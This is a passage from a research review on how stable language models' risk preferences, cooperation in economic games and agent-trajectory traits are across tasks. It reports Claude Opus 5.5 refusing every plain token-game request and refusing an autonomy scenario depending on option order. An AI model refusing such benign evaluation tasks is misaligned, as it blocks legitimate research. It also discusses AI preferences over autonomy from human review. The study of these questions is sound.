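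Within this task, the formula describes each open-weight model well with one pair of numbers, explaining between 89 and 98 percent of the variance in the difference between the two token scores. A related measure of fit for the proprietary models, which isn't directly comparable, ranged from 0.43 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.89 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The models' choices were also rarely circular (A over B, B over C and C over A).

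The models' answers were less consistent when the presentation changed. When offered two identical portfolios, several models almost always chose the one in the same position. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless because the user gets the same portfolio either way, and they report that the bias appears only when the portfolios are identical. However, their correction for the bias assumes that it adds a constant amount to every choice. If it did, the bias in Gemma 4 31B would outweigh a difference of more than 5 percentage points in expected return.

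Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others changed the choice between those two, although it should not have. A score of 1 means the odds of choosing one over the other did not change, and 0.5 means they changed threefold. Scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.50. The same β and κ therefore can't describe most of these models' choices both with and without the third portfolio.

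To check that their method can recover a known preference, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with a β of either 0.0001 or 0.0045. Their estimates of β on new portfolios were 0.000087 and 0.00456. The paper reports that both targets fall within the 95 percent confidence intervals, but intervals calculated from its standard errors exclude them. The differences are too small to matter in practice, so the method works when a model follows the formula.

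Qwen3-8B took part in both this study and the lotteries, where it was the only model without any overall risk aversion. It is "risk-averse" in one and not in the other, but the results are closer than the labels. By the formula, a portfolio with a return of 10 percent and a standard deviation of 30 is worth about 7 percent for certain to Qwen. The premium of 3 points is a tenth of the standard deviation. In the dollar lotteries, its premium of up to 4 percent of the expected value could be as much as 0.08 standard deviations. (This comparison extends the formula to a certain return, which the portfolio study didn't test.)

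The portfolio results therefore establish a preference only in immediate answers to one kind of choice. Buchanan and Foster leave open whether it would persist with longer reasoning, with fuller instructions or in decisions outside finance.

### Droughts, pensions and an AI's autonomy

Mikaelson and colleagues tested models on 13 short scenarios that were closer to practical decisions, and compared each model's choices with its choices in bare gambles that had the same average and spread. Six scenarios concerned people, including one about choosing crops during a drought. The other seven concerned an AI system's own situation, including its computing power and its freedom to act without review.

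The details made Opus 5 more cautious in nine of the 13 scenarios. They made GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro more cautious in only the one about a teachers' pension fund, and had no significant effect on Sonnet 5. A model could therefore look risk-neutral in a lottery and when choosing crops, but still avoid risk with other people's retirement savings.

Opus 5 wasn't fully consistent even within the pension scenario. It chose a sure return of 5 percent a year in one run and the alternative, an even chance of 12 or 2 percent, in another. It discussed the fund's duty to the teachers in both answers.

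The autonomy scenario shows why a practical decision can be hard to score. Under one set of rules, an AI can make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review. Under the other, it has an even chance of being allowed 80 or 10, an average of 45. Opus 5 chose the 14, which counts as extreme risk aversion. But it explained that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake and that less freedom might be better. If that is accurate, 45 isn't a better result than 14, and choosing 14 need not reflect caution about risk. The study acknowledges that the explanation may not be the real cause of the choice, but the score still depends on the assumption that the model wants more autonomy.

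Risk-averse choices could also be very stable. In three scenarios where a bad outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, rewording moved the switching point by only 1 to 6 percent of the range of outcomes. In three others, where the model had to judge for itself how bad a low number was, the switching point moved by 15 to 24 percent. These results suggest that a clear rule makes choices repeatable, whether the rule is to maximize the average or to keep the bridge open.

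Context affected the older models' choices more often. Across these scenarios and eight versions of the token game, it significantly changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 cases, Sonnet 4's in 11 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but their successors' choices in at most one. The older models more often chose based on the story rather than the numbers, and poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain this. When Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the option with the lower expected value, it had nearly always stated an expected value, and the values it stated were rarely wrong.

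This makes the newer models easier to predict but not necessarily better advisers, since the best choices for a pension fund and a game of tokens may differ. It also tends to lower the repeatability of risk-taking, because the models differ less from one another.

Claude Opus 5.5 doesn't fit this trend, but the researchers couldn't give it a risk profile because of its refusals. It refused every request to play the plain token game for itself. In the autonomy scenario, its refusal rate depended on the order of the options. It refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first, and 1 percent when the sure option came first.

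### A general principle and a particular choice

These experiments compare choices with other choices. *Alignment Revisited* compares them with a model's stated principles. In this 2025 study, Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked general questions about matters such as fairness and risk, each in 11 wordings. They then gave the models concrete choices and measured how often each choice matched the principle the model had favored. The simplest measure of the gap is

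D = |P(principle in context) − P(principle when stated)|

For example, if a model endorses a principle in 9 of 11 general questions and follows it in 5 of 10 concrete choices, the gap is |0.50 − 0.82|, or about 0.32. Across the six risk questions, the average gap was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 had a gap of 1.0 on one question, and without it, its average would be 0.36.

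Some of this gap is probably noise, because the six questions had only 39 concrete risk prompts between them, or about six or seven each. A model that favored each principle half the time in both kinds of prompt would still show an average gap of about 0.20 by chance. The chance gap would be smaller for a model that leaned more strongly one way, but Gemini's 0.260 is not strong evidence of a contradiction.

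Gu and colleagues also report Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole probability distributions. One of Gemini's risk questions has a divergence of 0.000 despite a gap of 0.312, which can't happen if the probabilities of the two principles add up to 1. The likely reason is that neutral answers count toward neither principle, which makes the divergence hard to interpret.

A more basic problem with their example risk prompt is that neither choice contradicts a stated belief in risk neutrality. The prompt offers 50 dollars for certain or an even chance of 100 dollars, so both options are worth 50 dollars on average. A second version adds that most players recently chose the gamble. A model that changes its answer in this version may only be using other people's choices to break a tie. A sure 40 dollars would be a better test, because a risk-neutral model should then gamble regardless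 of what other players did.

The researchers also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but excluded it because it gave neutral replies to 84 percent of the general questions on average. It did choose when given concrete situations, so they could have learned more about this model from those choices than from a survey of its principles.

### When a model counts as risk-averse

A label such as "risk-averse" is best supported when it is limited to one format and names the conditions. For example, Ministral 3 8B is risk-averse when it chooses between portfolios with a single-token answer, and Kimi K3 is risk-averse when it plays for tokens on a person's behalf. For Opus 5 the wording matters too, since rewording the token game can move its switching point about as much as changing who benefits.

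The evidence that models have consistent attitudes to risk is weaker across formats. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 swap order in risk-taking when the stakes change from tokens to dollars, and Kimi's caution depends on whom it is playing for. GPT-5.6 Sol is the easiest to describe in general terms, as nearly risk-neutral, but even that description doesn't hold when a decision involves a pension fund or very large sums.

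For practical decisions, the scenarios support narrower descriptions, for example that Opus 5 tends to be cautious about changes to an AI's own powers. But the scenarios are still hypothetical, and their stated odds are exactly one half. An agent at work has to notice a risk and estimate its probability before deciding whether to take it, and the probability of disaster may be one in a thousand. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers to lotteries may not predict what agents do in such situations, and they have not yet tested whether their risk profiles predict behavior such as breaking safety rules.

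## Cooperation across economic games

Cooperating in an economic game means giving something up so that others gain. In most of these games, a player's payoff depends partly on what someone else chooses. A model's choices can therefore reflect its predictions of what others will do as well as its own inclinations, which makes them harder to interpret than choices between lotteries.

### Three games and what they have in common

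In the prisoner's dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. A player gets more points by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Mutual defection is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

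The public goods game extends this problem to a group. Suppose four players have 100 points each, and the organizer doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution. If everyone contributes all their points, each player ends with 200. If one player keeps their 100 points while the others contribute theirs, that player ends with 250 and the others with 150 each.

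In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money with another, who must accept the division. The first player earns the most by keeping everything. Expectations about the other player don't matter, and giving doesn't increase the total.

A model with a general disposition to give up something of its own to benefit others should give more than other models in all three games. Its rate of giving could differ from game to game, but its rank among models should stay the same, which is cross-task consistency. Narrower motives would produce different patterns. A model that tries to maximize the total number of points would cooperate in the first two games but have no reason to give anything in the third. A model that believes in equal shares would give away half as dictator but might still defect against a partner it expects to defect.

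People show some consistency across economic games. Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) had the same people play several games and found that their cooperative choices were correlated. They called the underlying tendency a "cooperative phenotype". Reigstad, Strømland and Tinghög (2017), in *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, also found positive correlations among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. In *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, people tended to behave consistently across ten situations that involved generosity, trust, free-riding and other aspects of cooperation.

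### Twenty-five models in 38 games

The largest comparison of models, Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (April 2026), covers 25 models from seven developers across 38 games and 51,906 trials. Ten of the games measured cooperation: four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, and games about a shared resource, a restaurant bill and a crowded bar. Most lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number in advance. The letters labeling the options were neutral and changed at random, so a preference for one letter can't explain the results.

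Average cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In coordination games, where players mostly gain by matching each other's choices, scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85. The standard deviation was 6 percent of the mean for coordination scores and about 52 percent for cooperation, with the latter calculated from the published averages.

This spread does not show that the models are consistent across games, because Affonso does not report how they ranked in each one. Suppose one model always cooperates in seven of the ten games and never in the other three, while a second model does the reverse. Their averages would be 70 and 30 percent, but the second would still be more cooperative in three games. Only an average near zero, like GPT-5 Nano's, mostly rules out such reversals.

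The trust games give limited evidence of how far the disposition to cooperate extends. In the basic version, a player sends tokens to a partner, the organizer triples them, and the partner decides how many to return. GPT-5 Nano scored lowest on both trust and cooperation. But Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated only 19.9 percent of the time, had a trust score of 0.59, slightly above the average for Anthropic's six models. Across the seven developers' averages, the rank correlation between cooperation and trust is 0.18 with Llama and 0.89 without it. Seven developers are too few to tell whether Llama is an outlier or whether the two behaviors are separate.

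### The same models in three one-shot games

Li and Shirado (2025) report results for each game separately in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. They tested four pairs of models 100 times per game. Only one model in each pair used extended reasoning.

| Model | Dictator: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 95% | 96% |
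| o1 (reasoning) | 0.42 | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.47 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.30 | 3% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.49 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.41 | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 0.32 | 96% | 93% |

Models ranked in largely the same order in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, which are very similar games (rank correlation 0.88). Their order in the dictator game was less similar, with correlations of 0.60 with the public goods game and 0.29 with the prisoner's dilemma. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its money as dictator but cooperated in only three of 100 prisoner's dilemmas.

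Even these correlations partly reflect reasoning, which lowered all three measures. Among the four models without reasoning, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma still correlates at 0.8 with contributions in the public goods game, but at −0.8 with giving in the dictator game. Claude gave the least as dictator and cooperated the most in the prisoner's dilemma. Four models are too few to be conclusive, but the pattern fits a willingness to raise the group's total payoff better than a general willingness to give.

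### What reasoning does to cooperation

The paired models, such as GPT-4o and o1, differ in more than their reasoning, so Li and Shirado also varied the reasoning of GPT-4o alone. GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of public goods games when it answered directly and in 33 percent when it first worked through 15 reasoning steps. Five or six steps were enough to produce most of the drop. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 57.7 percent.

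GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, so that plan made the player's own payoff the goal. Reasoning might have less effect, or the opposite effect, if the plan started from the group's payoff.

Reasoning also lowered groups' earnings. When four copies of GPT-4o played ten rounds of a public goods game, they earned an average of 3,932 points, while four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no extended reasoning, justified its contributions there by citing the project's total earnings. This contrasts sharply with its 19.9 percent result in Affonso's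 games.

Reasoning does not always lower cooperation much. Extended thinking lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cooperation by only 4 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 6 in the public goods game. In the 2026 study, Affonso found average cooperation rates of 39.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 without thinking and 39.3 percent with it, and 28.5 and 26.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6 percent compared with 31.0. This may be because most of these games were repeated. Careful reasoning about a single round favors defection, but over ten rounds a selfish player may gain by keeping a partner's goodwill.

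### Rules that depend on the partner

In a repeated game, a player can respond to what its partner has done. The best-known rule, tit-for-tat, is to cooperate in the first round and then copy the partner's previous move. Over ten rounds, a tit-for-tat player cooperates 100 percent of the time with a partner who always cooperates, and 10 percent of the time with one who always defects. If the partner defects first and then also plays tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, so the player cooperates 50 percent of the time.

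The tit-for-tat player follows one rule without exception, but it looks inconsistent from these rates alone, and an ICC would count the differences between partners as variation within the player. A player who tossed a coin every round would follow no rule, yet its rate would be steadier, at about 50 percent with each partner. The two players differ in how often they cooperate after the partner has cooperated and how often they do so after the partner has defected. These conditional rates are 100 and 0 percent for tit-for-tat, and both are about 50 percent for the coin-tosser.

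Affonso calculated both rates for every model, pooled over the cooperation games:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
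| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

None of these 25 models cooperated unconditionally. Even Opus 4.6, the most cooperative, almost always defected after its partner defected. GPT-5 Nano came close to defecting unconditionally. Unusually, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after its partner defected (22.2 percent) than after its partner cooperated (14.3 percent).

These rates also show how much an average depends on the partners. If a partner cooperates in a share *q* of rounds, a model's cooperation after the first round is roughly

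rate = *q* × P(cooperate after cooperation) + (1 − *q*) × P(cooperate after defection)

Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72 percent of the preceding rounds and Claude Haiku 4.5's in 50 percent, partly because Opus faced only fixed strategies while Haiku also faced other models. The formula gives cooperation rates of about 68 percent for Opus and 37 percent for Haiku. With Haiku's partners, Opus would have cooperated only about 49 percent of the time, shrinking the gap between the two models from 32 points to 12. This somewhat underestimates how cooperative Opus is, because some of its partners cooperated in response to its cooperation. Affonso interprets the gap between Anthropic's smaller and larger models as a sign that cooperation grows with capability, but the difference in partners still accounts for a good part of that gap.

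### The last round

A partner can't retaliate after the last round, so cooperation that depends on the threat of punishment should stop there. In a 10-round game, two selfish players who both expect defection in round 10 have no reason to cooperate in round 9 either, and by backward induction the same is true of every earlier round. People don't follow this logic fully, and typically still cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

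Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 cooperated at almost the same rate in round 9, 54.1 and 55.6 percent. In round 10, the last, Gemini never cooperated, while Opus's rate barely changed. Gemini's cooperation therefore depended on having another round to play, as did nearly all of GPT-4.1's. Sonnet 4.5 fell between these two models and Opus. Someone who deployed Gemini 3 Pro as a negotiator could see it cooperate throughout a long relationship and then defect in the final deal.

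Affonso suggests that Opus treats cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges that Opus may not have applied backward induction. The conditional rates fit a simpler explanation, that Opus reciprocates its partner's moves, including in the last round. This would also explain why its cooperation rate fell from 100 to 57 percent without a change of rule, since it met more defections as the game went on.

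Other rules depend on the payoffs or on who the partner is. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models cooperated more as the multiplier in a public goods game rose from 1.1 to 2.9. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), models learned how similar the other player was to them, and some cooperated only above a certain threshold of similarity. Raising the benefits of cooperation lowered that threshold, while multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference. Both results fit a stable rule, because multiplying every payoff by the same number leaves the incentives the same. But *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that such scaling affected cooperation, and that the effect varied with the model and the prompt language.

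### New versions of the same model

Successive versions of a model can differ as much as models from different companies. In Affonso's tests, which paired the models below with the same kinds of partners, cooperation in OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3 percent for GPT-5 Mini. In Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 percent in version 2.0 to 28.5 percent in 2.5 and 56.8 percent in 3. The rate of cooperation after a partner cooperated also fell in OpenAI's models, from 67.2 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 10.5 percent for GPT-5 Mini.

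The paper highlights a 33-fold decline in cooperation for OpenAI, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with the smaller GPT-5 Nano. Among the Mini models, the decline is eightfold. The trends also don't extend to each company's whole range of models. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 35.7 percent, was well below Gemini 3 Pro's 56.2 percent. Anthropic's four larger models varied much less, from 69.0 to 71.5 percent, but they span only versions 4.5 and 4.6.

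### The story around the payoffs

All of Affonso's prompts described the games plainly. Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, had placed the same payoffs in five stories, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2, all since replaced, 300 times on each combination of game and story.

GPT-4 always cooperated in the story about friends, in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, it mostly defected in the other stories, where Phelps and Russell (2024), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, describe its scores as being at the floor. GPT-4's explanation, when prompted for one, was that the players' goal was to benefit the friendship. The story may therefore have changed the goal the model inferred, and not just how it valued the same points. A person who defects against a business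 rival and cooperates with a friend isn't necessarily inconsistent, and the same applies to the model.

Later work also finds that the setting matters. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) reports that the story about friends raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points compared with the business story, but it recalculated this figure from published rates for three models instead of running new tests. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested 14 models with realistic scenarios. Adding explicit payoffs made the models 10.6 percentage points less likely to choose what was best for everyone in the prisoner's dilemma and in Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome. When given only the payoffs, without a scenario, models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas on average.

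In contrast, *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (October 2026) found that several models kept cooperating more than people do even when the options were called blue and yellow. Those models also hardly adjusted to changes in the strategic setting that altered people's behavior. Their steady cooperation may have depended little on a partner's conduct or the incentives.

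## Behavioral traits in the recorded work of AI agents

Researchers who use a questionnaire, a lottery or an economic game choose in advance which disposition to measure, such as caution or generosity. They can instead collect logs of agents at work and look for habits that distinguish one model from another. A log of one run, often called a trajectory, contains what the model wrote at each step, which tools it used and what the tools returned. It involves no rating scale or lettered options, so the response biases that distort questionnaires probably have little effect on it.

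The drawback of using recorded work is that nobody assigned the models to tasks evenly. If one model appears mostly in logs of debugging and another mostly in logs of customer service, their recorded behavior will differ even if both would do the same job in the same way.

### Turning logs into numbers

In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues collected 345,667 published runs from 21 benchmarks and sorted them into 12 categories of work, such as software engineering, web browsing and office work. They discarded runs with too few steps or an unidentified harness, and models that appeared in only one category. From each combination of model, category and harness, they drew at most 30 runs, balancing successes and failures where the logs recorded them. This left 27,803 runs from 80 models in 50 harnesses. The balancing keeps a weak model from looking different just because it fails more often,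 but it also means that the behavioral profiles describe an artificial mix of successes and failures.

Each run was described by 318 features, of which 211 describe actions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 947,383 steps, picked up to three short quotes from each, and assigned every quote to one of ten kinds of action, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The features record how often each kind occurs, which kinds occur together, which follow which, and whether they come early or late in the run. The other 107 features describe language, such as the percentage of words that are negations or expressions of politeness. They come from LIWC-22, a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories.

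To make runs comparable, Zhao and colleagues fitted this equation to every feature:

feature = overall average + task effect + harness effect + model effect + residual

They then subtracted the task and harness effects. Suppose planning makes up 40 percent of a model's labeled actions in one run, the type of task raises planning 5 points above average, and the harness raises it by 10. The adjusted figure is 25 percent. The equation has to include the model effect. Without it, a harness used mainly by models that plan a lot would appear to cause the planning, and the adjustment would remove the models' own habit.

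The equation assumes that the effects are additive. If a harness makes one model plan more and another plan less, a single harness effect cannot describe both, and the adjusted scores will still contain the difference.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, avoided most of this problem by running 38 models in one harness. From about 154,000 runs on four coding benchmarks, they report that model families differ in how they divide effort between editing and testing, when they move from exploring code to changing it, and how often they backtrack, meaning that an edit takes the code further from a known correct fix. These patterns were stable across the benchmarks. However, the instructions still varied between families, which could account for some of the differences. Claude models did better with a numerical target, such as making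 at least 50 tool calls. Gemini and Grok models responded to such targets with empty calls, so Gupta and colleagues told those models only to use tools as much as possible.

### Three filters

Zhao and colleagues kept only features that passed three tests. The first was split-half reliability, which checks that a model's average in a category does not depend on a few unusual runs. They randomly split each model's runs in a category in half, averaged the feature in each half, and correlated the two sets of averages. They then used the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust the correlation for the halved number of runs, and required a result of at least 0.7, or about 0.54 before adjustment. This left 179 features.

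Next, for every two categories with at least four models in common, they correlated the models' averages in one category with their averages in the other. They kept the features with a mean correlation of at least 0.3, which left 118. Finally, they kept only the features with an ICC of at least 0.10. Of the 79 features left, 31 describe actions and 48 describe language.

The threshold of 0.3 comes from Mischel's ceiling for people, but it is easier to reach here because these scores are averages over many runs instead of single acts. Noise can't explain much of a low correlation, because all 79 features have a split-half reliability of at least 0.85. With a reliability of 0.90, an observed correlation of 0.30 implies a true correlation of only 0.33, so a feature at the threshold depends mostly on the task. Most features exceeded the threshold. Their median cross-task correlation, calculated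 from the published values, is 0.49, and the highest is 0.73.

An ICC of 0.10 means that 90 percent of the adjusted variance lies between runs of the same model. The median ICC across the 79 features is 0.20, and only three features exceed the animal average of 0.37: use of the word "we", words about affiliation, and a summary score for confident, socially oriented language. One run is therefore weak evidence about a model, but an average over 30 runs has a reliability of about 0.77 when the ICC is 0.10 and about 0.88 when it is 0.20. A company that runs an agent thousands of times could rely on these averages much more than someone trying to predict how one job will go.

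### Six factors and two models

Factor analysis identifies groups of features that rise and fall together across models and replaces each group with a single score. Zhao and colleagues found two factors among the action features and four among the language features, and named them afterward. The table shows the scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 in standard deviations above or below the average model.

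| Factor | What a high-scoring model does | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planful | States its next move at almost every step | 1.98 | −2.65 |
| Deliberate | Analyzes what it has just observed before acting | −1.07 | −1.16 |
| Talkative | Writes full sentences instead of terse notes | 0.46 | −0.83 |
| Responsible | Writes "we", "you", "please" and "thanks" | −1.30 | 0.95 |
| Energetic | Narrates its own checking, with words such as "Great" | −0.79 | −1.24 |
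| Absolutist | Uses words such as "not", "never" and "always" | −0.96 | 0.67 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 are about equally deliberate, but they differ by more than 4.5 standard deviations on the planful factor. Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeps announcing what it will do next, while GPT-5.1 tends to plan once and then run long batches of commands.

Some of the trait names are misleading. "Responsible" refers to polite, inclusive wording, so Claude Sonnet 4.6's low score is no reason to deny it access to a company's database. "Talkative" refers to the form of the sentences, not how much a model writes.

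Scores on the planful factor may also depend on what the logs include, because the features cover a model's reasoning only where the log contains it. OpenAI doesn't publish the full reasoning of models such as o3 and GPT-5, which score −1.65 and −1.25. These models may plan as much as others do, but in reasoning that isn't in the logs. Hidden reasoning can't fully explain the low scores, though, since GPT-4.1 has none and scores −1.10.

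The two action factors account for 78 percent of the variance in the action features, but overlap among the features weakens this as evidence of an underlying structure. Of the 31 features, 20 count planning or reasoning labels in some form, such as planning early in a run, late in a run, or after an evaluation. A model that receives many planning labels will score high on most of the planning features, whatever the reason for the labels.

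The published scores also include what looks like an accidental retest. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, once with a release date in its name and once without, apparently because the logs used two names for one model. On five of the six factors, the two entries differ by 0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations, or 0.54 on average, while two models picked at random would differ by about 1.1. On the sixth, the absolutist factor, they differ by 3.0 standard deviations, with one entry near the top of the list and the other below average. One pair is little evidence, but it suggests that scores on the other five factors are moderately repeatable, and it doesn't support the repeatability of the absolutist factor.

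### Comparison with Big Five scores

Zhao and colleagues correlated the six factors with the models' own answers to a Big Five questionnaire and found a mean absolute correlation of 0.11. Extraversion correlated at 0.07 with the energetic factor, and conscientiousness at 0.12 with the planful factor. Agreeableness correlated at −0.20 with the responsible factor, where a positive correlation was expected.

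The published p-values imply that about 65 models had both kinds of score. With that many models, 30 correlations between unrelated scores would have a mean absolute value of about 0.10, so the observed average is almost exactly what chance would produce. Any one pair could still be weakly related. The 95 percent confidence interval for the correlation of 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.35, which includes the 0.30 that Zhao and colleagues give as typical of people.

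The result doesn't necessarily mean that models describe themselves wrongly. Meyer and colleagues found that most of the differences between models' Big Five scores came from response bias, so such scores could hardly predict anything else. The traits also match the factors only loosely. For example, a model could be outgoing in any sense that matters to a user and still rarely write "let me check".

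### Labels, related models and benchmark work

Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-OSS-120B's labels against those of one human annotator on 56 steps from eight runs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 over all ten kinds of action, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B marked planning in 22 of the steps, and the human marked it in 11. Random mistakes would blur the differences between models, so they can't explain why the features are so repeatable, but a systematic mistake could. If GPT-OSS-120B counts "let me look at the file" as a plan, a model that habitually writes such phrases will appear to plan often in every task. GPT-OSS-120B is also one of the 80 models in the study.

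About 45 percent of the language features passed all three filters, compared with 15 percent of the action features. This is broader evidence for a stable style than for stable conduct, although the gap may exist partly because a program counts words more accurately than a model labels actions.

The 80 models include many successive versions from the same developers. Newer models tend to score lower on the responsible factor (r = −0.68 with release date, or almost half the variance) and on the energetic factor (r = −0.53). Some of the apparent differences between individual models may reflect the styles of a few developers at different times. Repeating the analysis with one developer left out at a time would show how much the factors depend on this, but Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test.

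All of the runs come from benchmarks, though the paper calls them real-world data. Of these runs, 51 percent come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its tasks are spread over six of the 12 categories, including science, security and software engineering. A correlation between a model's behavior in "science" and in "security" may therefore partly show that the model behaves the same way in two sets of command-line tasks.

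Zhao and colleagues answer part of this concern by removing each category in turn and repeating the whole analysis on the other 11. In all 12 repetitions, 18 of the 31 action features and 38 of the 48 language features that had originally passed the filters passed again. Both action factors also reappeared every time, with nearly the same composition. The absolutist factor was the least stable. It changed substantially when they removed software engineering and had no counterpart when they removed dialogue.

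The check shows that the results don't depend on any one category. But it never removes all of Terminal-Bench at once, and it compares the features that make up each factor rather than the models' scores. A stricter test would use 11 categories to predict which models will be most planful in the twelfth.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) came closer to ordinary use by profiling 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.7 Max, on 86 everyday tasks such as planning a trip. The subjects of the tasks came from records of what people ask Claude to do, and a simulated user answered questions and asked for revisions. Each model did every task three times. An AI judge then classified its behavior on 23 points, such as whether it asks questions before answering and whether it admits that it can't meet all of the user's requirements. The judge agreed with the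 majority of three human annotators in 84 percent of cases (kappa 0.83), far better than the agreement in Zhao and colleagues' study.

Profiles built from entirely different sets of tasks still distinguished the models. For example, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often left them unstated. In a separate test on eight models, Song and colleagues also tried Zhao and colleagues' action labels. A simple classifier given only those labels correctly identified which of two models had produced a run in 87 percent of cases, on tasks it had not seen in training. This supports the claim that action labels carry information about the model, though a quirk of no practical importance would be enough to identify one.

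The same study compared the profiles of related models, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.80 for all pairs of models, 0.93 within GPT-5.6, and 0.91 within both Qwen and Gemma. Claude models were less alike than the average pair, at 0.77, mainly because Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5 differed greatly. Treating related models as independent cases is therefore a serious error for some families and a minor one for others.

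### Consistency within one system

Zhao and colleagues asked whether models keep the same positions relative to one another. In *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents*, Banerjee and Raichura (2026) asked whether a single system behaves similarly from run to run. In August 2026 they analyzed 9,191 attempts at software problems by six systems built on older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and three sizes of Llama.

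They described each run with 12 features, such as its length and how often it produced errors, and trained a program to predict from these whether the run had succeeded. For every run they then calculated how much each feature had raised or lowered the predicted odds of success. The resulting list of 12 numbers, φ, serves as the run's signature. The Behavioral Consistency Metric, or BCM, is the average similarity between signatures:

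BCM = average of cos(φ<sub>i</sub>, φ<sub>j</sub>) over all pairs of runs

If signatures had only two features, two runs with the signatures (0.4, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.4) would have a similarity of 1, because the signatures point in the same direction. A third run full of errors might have the signature (−0.4, −0.2), which has a similarity of −1 with both. The BCM for the three runs is (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

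| System | BCM across tasks | BCM within a task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.833 | 0.807 | 43% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.766 | 0.564 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.814 | 0.897 (only four tasks) | 25% |
| Llama 405B | 0.071 | 0.348 | 26% |
| Llama 70B | 0.065 | 0.305 | 17% |
| Llama 8B | 0.086 | 0.319 | 15% |

GPT-4o and Llama 405B solved about the same share of problems but had very different BCMs, so consistency and success are separate properties. An agent that fails the same way every time would also score high for consistency. The GPT-4o figures come from only 116 runs.

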